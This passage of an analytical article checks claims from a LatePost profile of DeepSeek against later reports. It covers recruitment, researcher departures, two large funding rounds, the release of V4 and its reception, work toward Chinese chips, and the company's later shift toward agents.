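These lists are less useful for judging who mattered most. The V3 report lists names alphabetically within each role, so the person behind a crucial idea can appear next to somebody who fixed a small fault. It also credits data annotators and business staff, so the total depends on whom one counts. KrASIA counted 139 engineers among those credited. R1's paper separates core contributors from the rest but doesn't specify what each person did.

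Author lists also leave out the people DeepSeek turned away. *面试完DeepSeek后，我有种幻灭感* (白鲸实验室, 2026) reports that DeepSeek received more than 10,000 CVs soon after advertising for staff in June 2026, and that a person close to the company expected the total to reach six figures. Some disappointed applicants suspected DeepSeek of holding "KPI interviews", which companies use to meet a recruitment target without intending to hire. They had no proof, but such targets would fit badly with Liang's claim to have no KPIs.

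Other applicants described a demanding programming test. In *程序员面试背了十年的八股文，被DeepSeek废了*, 字母AI (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer described two rounds of coding interviews, which normally last 70 minutes. An earlier article by 字母AI covers a candidate from Huawei's programme for exceptional young engineers who, by his own account, walked out when the interviewer suspected him of copying code. Chi had also faced a hard written test and three interviews in 2023, so the selection was tough well before DeepSeek became famous. Without figures for the applicants, nobody can tell whether the staff are young because DeepSeek turned older people away or because few of them applied.

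### Doubling every department

The June advertisement announced a plan to at least double every department. 姜凡 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* that it covered 33 kinds of job in Beijing and Hangzhou, all open to interns, and was DeepSeek's largest public recruitment drive so far. A person close to the company told 姜凡 that it had never had more than 200 staff, over half of them working on algorithms. More than a hundred people could share one technical document, in which everyone saw what the others were doing. This matches the profile's account of the research team's size and openness, but the unnamed source could be one of LatePost's.

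In September, Cui advertised about 150 more jobs, mainly for engineers with two to ten years' experience, though he also welcomed new graduates. The rule that Xinmin Weekly described would have excluded an engineer with nine years' experience. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗* that none of the jobs was in AI research, and puts the company's staff at 300 to 500. If that estimate is right, filling the new posts would enlarge DeepSeek by 30 to 50%.

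DeepSeek began to look for experienced people because its work had changed. Cui said that data, machines, training jobs and user requests were growing so quickly that the company had to upgrade or rewrite many of its back-end systems. People who have kept a large service running are useful for that work, but a new graduate may be just as good at finding a new model design. DeepSeek could therefore still prefer new graduates for research while dropping that preference elsewhere.

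Growth will put more strain on the flat structure. If the research team doubles too, Liang would need 100 hours a week to spend half an hour with each member, and would struggle even to attend every team's meetings. He seems to expect some of this. In the summary of the transcript that 虎嗅网 published, he says that some departments will become more hierarchical as the company grows, while research stays flat and loosely organised. Cui already runs a team and recruits for it, so part of engineering has a manager below Liang. Research may keep the two levels that LatePost described, but they will apply to a smaller share of DeepSeek's staff if most of the new recruits are engineers.

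## Departures, funding and goals, checked against later events

LatePost's claims about DeepSeek's working hours are hard to check from outside, but its claims about departures, fundraising and V4 could soon be checked against events. Nearly all of the latter come from the April 2026 profile, published before V4 came out and before DeepSeek took any outside money, so LatePost could not have fitted its forecasts to the results.

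### Who left

According to LabIndex, the profile named four core researchers who had gone.

| Researcher | Known for | Destination in the profile | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Bingxuan | The first DeepSeek LLM | Tencent | Tencent's Hunyuan model team |
| Wei Haoran | DeepSeek-OCR, which turns text into images before a model reads it | Probably a big tech company | Employer unclear |
| Guo Daya | R1 | Probably a big tech company | ByteDance's Seed division |
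| Ruan Chong | Janus-Pro, which handles both images and text | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving start-up | Chief scientist at DeepRoute.ai |

The later reports on Wang, Guo and Ruan come from 冯雨晨, who also lists Luo Fuli, a V2 developer who joined Xiaomi in November 2025. Ruan's departure date is uncertain because LabIndex first says all four left between late 2025 and early 2026, then says Ruan left in early 2025, a year before starting at DeepRoute.ai. One of these dates is probably a mistake.

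The profile also claimed that more people had chosen to stay and that there had been no mass exit. DeepSeek's V4 report, published a few weeks later, supports this. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counts ten former employees among the report's nearly 300 contributors, or between 3 and 4%.

That percentage does not measure DeepSeek's staff turnover, though. The report credits people who worked on V4 and marks those who had since left, so it omits anyone who left before working on V4. If Ruan did leave in early 2025, he may not be on the list. Recent recruits also lower the percentage, because they add to the total and have had little time to leave.

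A wider count avoids some of these problems. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports that 25 of the 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek papers, or 6.4%, had left. Of the 15 people who appeared most often on the papers for the first three generations of models, two had left, or 13%. In a group that small, one fewer departure would have brought the rate down to about the overall average. Neither count suggests a mass exit or measures how much DeepSeek lost when R1's core author went to a competitor.

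冯雨晨 wrote in November that almost no departures had become public since the first funding round, and that those who had left earlier mostly joined big companies or universities instead of founding start-ups. This may be partly because Liang asked investors not to poach his employees and, according to Tech Buzz China, not to fund rival companies those employees started.

### Guo Daya's pay

On 16 April, LatePost reported, again without naming its sources, that ByteDance had hired Guo. Wang, the Bloomberg reporter who relayed the story, wrote that Guo's total pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options.

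Li Liang, a vice president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded the same day. According to Yicai Global (2026), he denied rumours of a salary of nearly 100 million yuan and said that everyone at Seed had the same pay structure, with no special conditions. He said it consisted of cash, plus options in ByteDance and its AI business Doubao that vest over four years.

His denial does not contradict LatePost's report as Bloomberg gave it. LatePost's figure was for total pay, not salary, and a standard structure can still include a very large number of options. An average of 100 million yuan a year would total 400 million over four years, presumably mostly in options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value can change much faster than the share's. For example, an option to buy at 100 yuan yields 50 yuan when the share is worth 150 and 100 yuan when it is worth 200,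 so a one-third rise in the share price doubles the gain. Any estimate is even less certain because ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange.

The move is well established, but the 100 million yuan figure is an estimate of what Guo might receive if the options do well. Tech Buzz China later described the package as "reportedly worth close to" that amount each year and left out the condition.

### From a valuation to two funding rounds

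In the profile, LatePost reported that DeepSeek's staff had begun to question what their shares and options were worth. MiniMax and Zhipu had gone public and their share prices were rising, while Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to follow. DeepSeek had never sold shares to outsiders, so nobody had set a price for the company. Liang had recently started work on a valuation.

Within weeks, other reports supported this claim. Insiders told the 36Kr reporter Zhou Xinyu that DeepSeek opened to outside investors in mid-April, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The Information, an American technology news site, reported on 15 June that the funding round had closed, citing two people with direct knowledge of it.

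The second funding round went less smoothly. DeepSeek paused it in late July after Liang's remarks to investors leaked, but 汪小龙 (2026) wrote in *梁文锋，只想用座机* that it had reportedly restarted less than ten days later with a target of 50 billion yuan. The target doubled in October.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | June 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Amount | More than 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
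| Valuation | More than $50 billion | About 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

The investors' contributions and the state shares come from The Information, as reported in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the second round, but company records allow a partial check. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found that Tencent and CATL's funds had each put in about 9.6% of the money, and the investment firm Monolith 7.2%. The Information's figures of 10 billion and 7.5 billion yuan would be 9.5% and 7.1% of 105.5 billion, so the proportions look right, but this does not confirm the amounts themselves.

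The capped return that Liang reportedly offered investors in 2023 is harder to confirm, because no institution has publicly described it. Under such a cap, investors collect profits only up to an agreed limit. The profile compares the offer to OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft.

In 2023 Liang had wanted to limit how much investors could earn, but by 2026 he could ask for different concessions. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) reports that first-round investors, apart from a national AI fund, had to put their money into entities he held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years.

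### Why DeepSeek raised so much

LatePost attributed the valuation to staff needing to know what their shares were worth. Tech Buzz China agrees, arguing that the first round was mainly meant to retain staff and that DeepSeek already had enough money for research. Liang also told investors in May that a stable team mattered more than money. According to 冯雨晨, DeepSeek now has an option plan with substantial grants for senior staff, though public ownership records show no clear sign of a holding company for employees.

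But the need for a share price does not explain the size of the rounds. DeepSeek could have set a price by selling a small stake, and it has only a few hundred employees. Zhou's sources also said that DeepSeek needed money to train larger models as well as to keep and recruit staff.

Estimates of what those models cost differ widely. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) puts a single training run for V4 at more than $500 million. A person close to DeepSeek told Tech Buzz China that a run costs only tens of millions, and that the lab spends $300–500 million a year. If the two estimates for a run count the same things, they can't both be right, and the lower one is closer to the cost DeepSeek published for V3.

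The cost of owning the machines better explains the size of the rounds. TMTPost reports that DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than two years of profit at High-Flyer, which 虎嗅网 puts at about 5 billion yuan a year. DeepSeek's own sales could not cover it either. The Information reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for those seven months and a net loss of about 715 million. The spending shows that much of the money was going to infrastructure, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek was short of money in April, because some of it may have come after the first round closed.

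Chip prices also help to explain why the second round doubled. According to TMTPost, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan. Liang had told investors he would need 50,000 chips of that generation for a much larger model. At the new price, they would cost roughly 119 billion yuan, more than the whole second round. The price rise accounts for about 25 billion yuan of that cost. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027, compared with somewhat over 2 trillion for the model DeepSeek was thought to be training.

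According to TMTPost, another reason for doubling the round was that DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. MiniMax's and Zhipu's rising share prices had unsettled DeepSeek's staff in the spring, but both companies had lost much of their market value by the time DeepSeek doubled the round, so that pressure had probably eased.

The Information reported in June that Mythos, a model from the American lab Anthropic, had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising its first round. Fear of a stronger rival is mainly a reason to buy more computing power, so this is consistent with DeepSeek needing money for larger models. 36Kr's sources said that Liang had also discussed an exclusive investment with the head of a major company, but would not give up the 20% stake it wanted. This would explain why he turned to several investors, but not why he needed the money.

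LatePost was therefore right about the valuation and probably right about one motive for it, but the cost of computing power explains much more of the 155 billion yuan DeepSeek reportedly raised.

### V4 arrives

The profile reported that V4 might come out in April, after an optimistic target of mid-February had passed. DeepSeek released it on 24 April, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026). The forecast was correct, but it came only a few weeks before the release. Another Chinese outlet, Chuangzhiji, also reported on 10 April that Liang had told staff to expect V4 late that month, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026).

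LatePost made a riskier prediction that V4 would be the strongest open model but not far ahead of everything else. Early assessments mostly support this. ChinaTalk found that V4 led the Chinese open models but had not caught up with closed American ones, and DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its own paper. The consultancy Gartner judged that V4 advanced the state of the art for open-weight models, but titled its note *DeepSeek V4 Is Iterative, Not Disruptive* (2026). Gartner published the note on release day, so it had little time to run its own tests.

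Programmers' experiences were mixed. A blogger translated by ChinaTalk tried V4 on four software projects and found that it had extensive knowledge of obscure programming problems and made few things up when working through long code, but sometimes lost track of a requirement. Another Chinese reviewer thought it too slow for real programming. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released by mid-June, soon put pressure on V4's lead among open models. Tech Buzz China describes GLM-5.2's coding performance as approaching that of leading Western models.

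The profile's forecast left some room for error, because LatePost also argued that "strong" increasingly depends on the task. A clear win over the American models or a loss to another open model at launch would still have counted against the forecast, but neither happened.

### Chinese chips and the failed training run

LatePost described support for Chinese chips as one of Liang's unusual priorities. V4 shows that he was serious about it, but also that DeepSeek still had much work to do. Huawei confirmed on release day that its Ascend systems could run V4. DeepSeek had written much of the low-level code in TileLang, which can translate the same program for different makes of chip, instead of relying entirely on Nvidia's CUDA. It also used Ascend chips to test software that cuts the time chips spend waiting for one another when a model's experts are on different machines.

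All this helps mainly with inference, the work of running a finished model. ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Training is harder to move to other chips because thousands of them have to work together for weeks, and a fault in a few can hold up the rest. For inference, a company can use small, separate groups of machines and replace one group without stopping the others.

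Zhou's story for 36Kr describes a drawback of this priority that LabIndex's summary of the profile does not mention. Zhou reported that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider said that the company was adapting to different chips at the time, that people disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang's demands were hard to reconcile with what the team could do. 36Kr blamed V4's delay on the move from Nvidia to Huawei and on changes in how DeepSeek made decisions.

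In the profile, DeepSeek fell behind on releases because Liang preferred original research, while in Zhou's account, technical trouble and an argument with the boss slowed it down. The two accounts don't contradict each other on any specific fact. LatePost reported that DeepSeek gave a small version of V4 to outside software developers around January 2026, which leaves about six months for a fresh start after a failure in mid-2025.

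Zhou's account still relies on unnamed insiders, and ChinaTalk's view that the push for Chinese chips "probably" caused the failed run is an inference. V4's training on Nvidia chips would make sense whether DeepSeek had tried Huawei's chips and given up or had never seriously tried to train the full model on them.

### The other priorities

V4 fits LatePost's description of a lab preoccupied with efficiency, and it continues the work that made V2 cheap. When processing a million tokens of text, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs about 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as its predecessor and about 10% as much memory for earlier text, according to Tech Buzz China.

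Liang's commitment to original research is harder to test, because almost any new technique could count. The profile's examples included Janus and DeepSeek-OCR, and the core researchers it named for both projects had left. DeepSeek may continue that work with other people, but a few departures can matter a lot to a small project even if they barely change the percentage of staff who have left.

The profile also said that Liang was not investing heavily in models that generate images, sound or video, because he did not think they were on the main path to intelligence. V4 was indeed released as a language model, but 36Kr's sources said DeepSeek had postponed such training because it lacked computing power and cash. In September, after the first funding round, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which 字母AI's *DeepSeek"推倒重来"* (2026) describes as natively multimodal, meaning built to handle more than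 text. The timing fits 36Kr's explanation, but a model that can interpret pictures doesn't necessarily generate them, so Liang may not have changed his mind.

Liang's reluctance to build agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, did not last. The profile noted that on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, V3.2 was only the twelfth most used model in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. Since early 2025, Zhipu had released five model updates aimed at agents or coding, MiniMax four and Moonshot three. But LatePost also noticed that DeepSeek was starting to recruit for agent products and wanted people who knew rival tools such as Claude Code. By June, Cui Tianyi's team was working on agent software, and DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Flash on 31 July. China Newsweek reports that DeepSeek kept the model's design and size but made it much better at agent tasks through further training.
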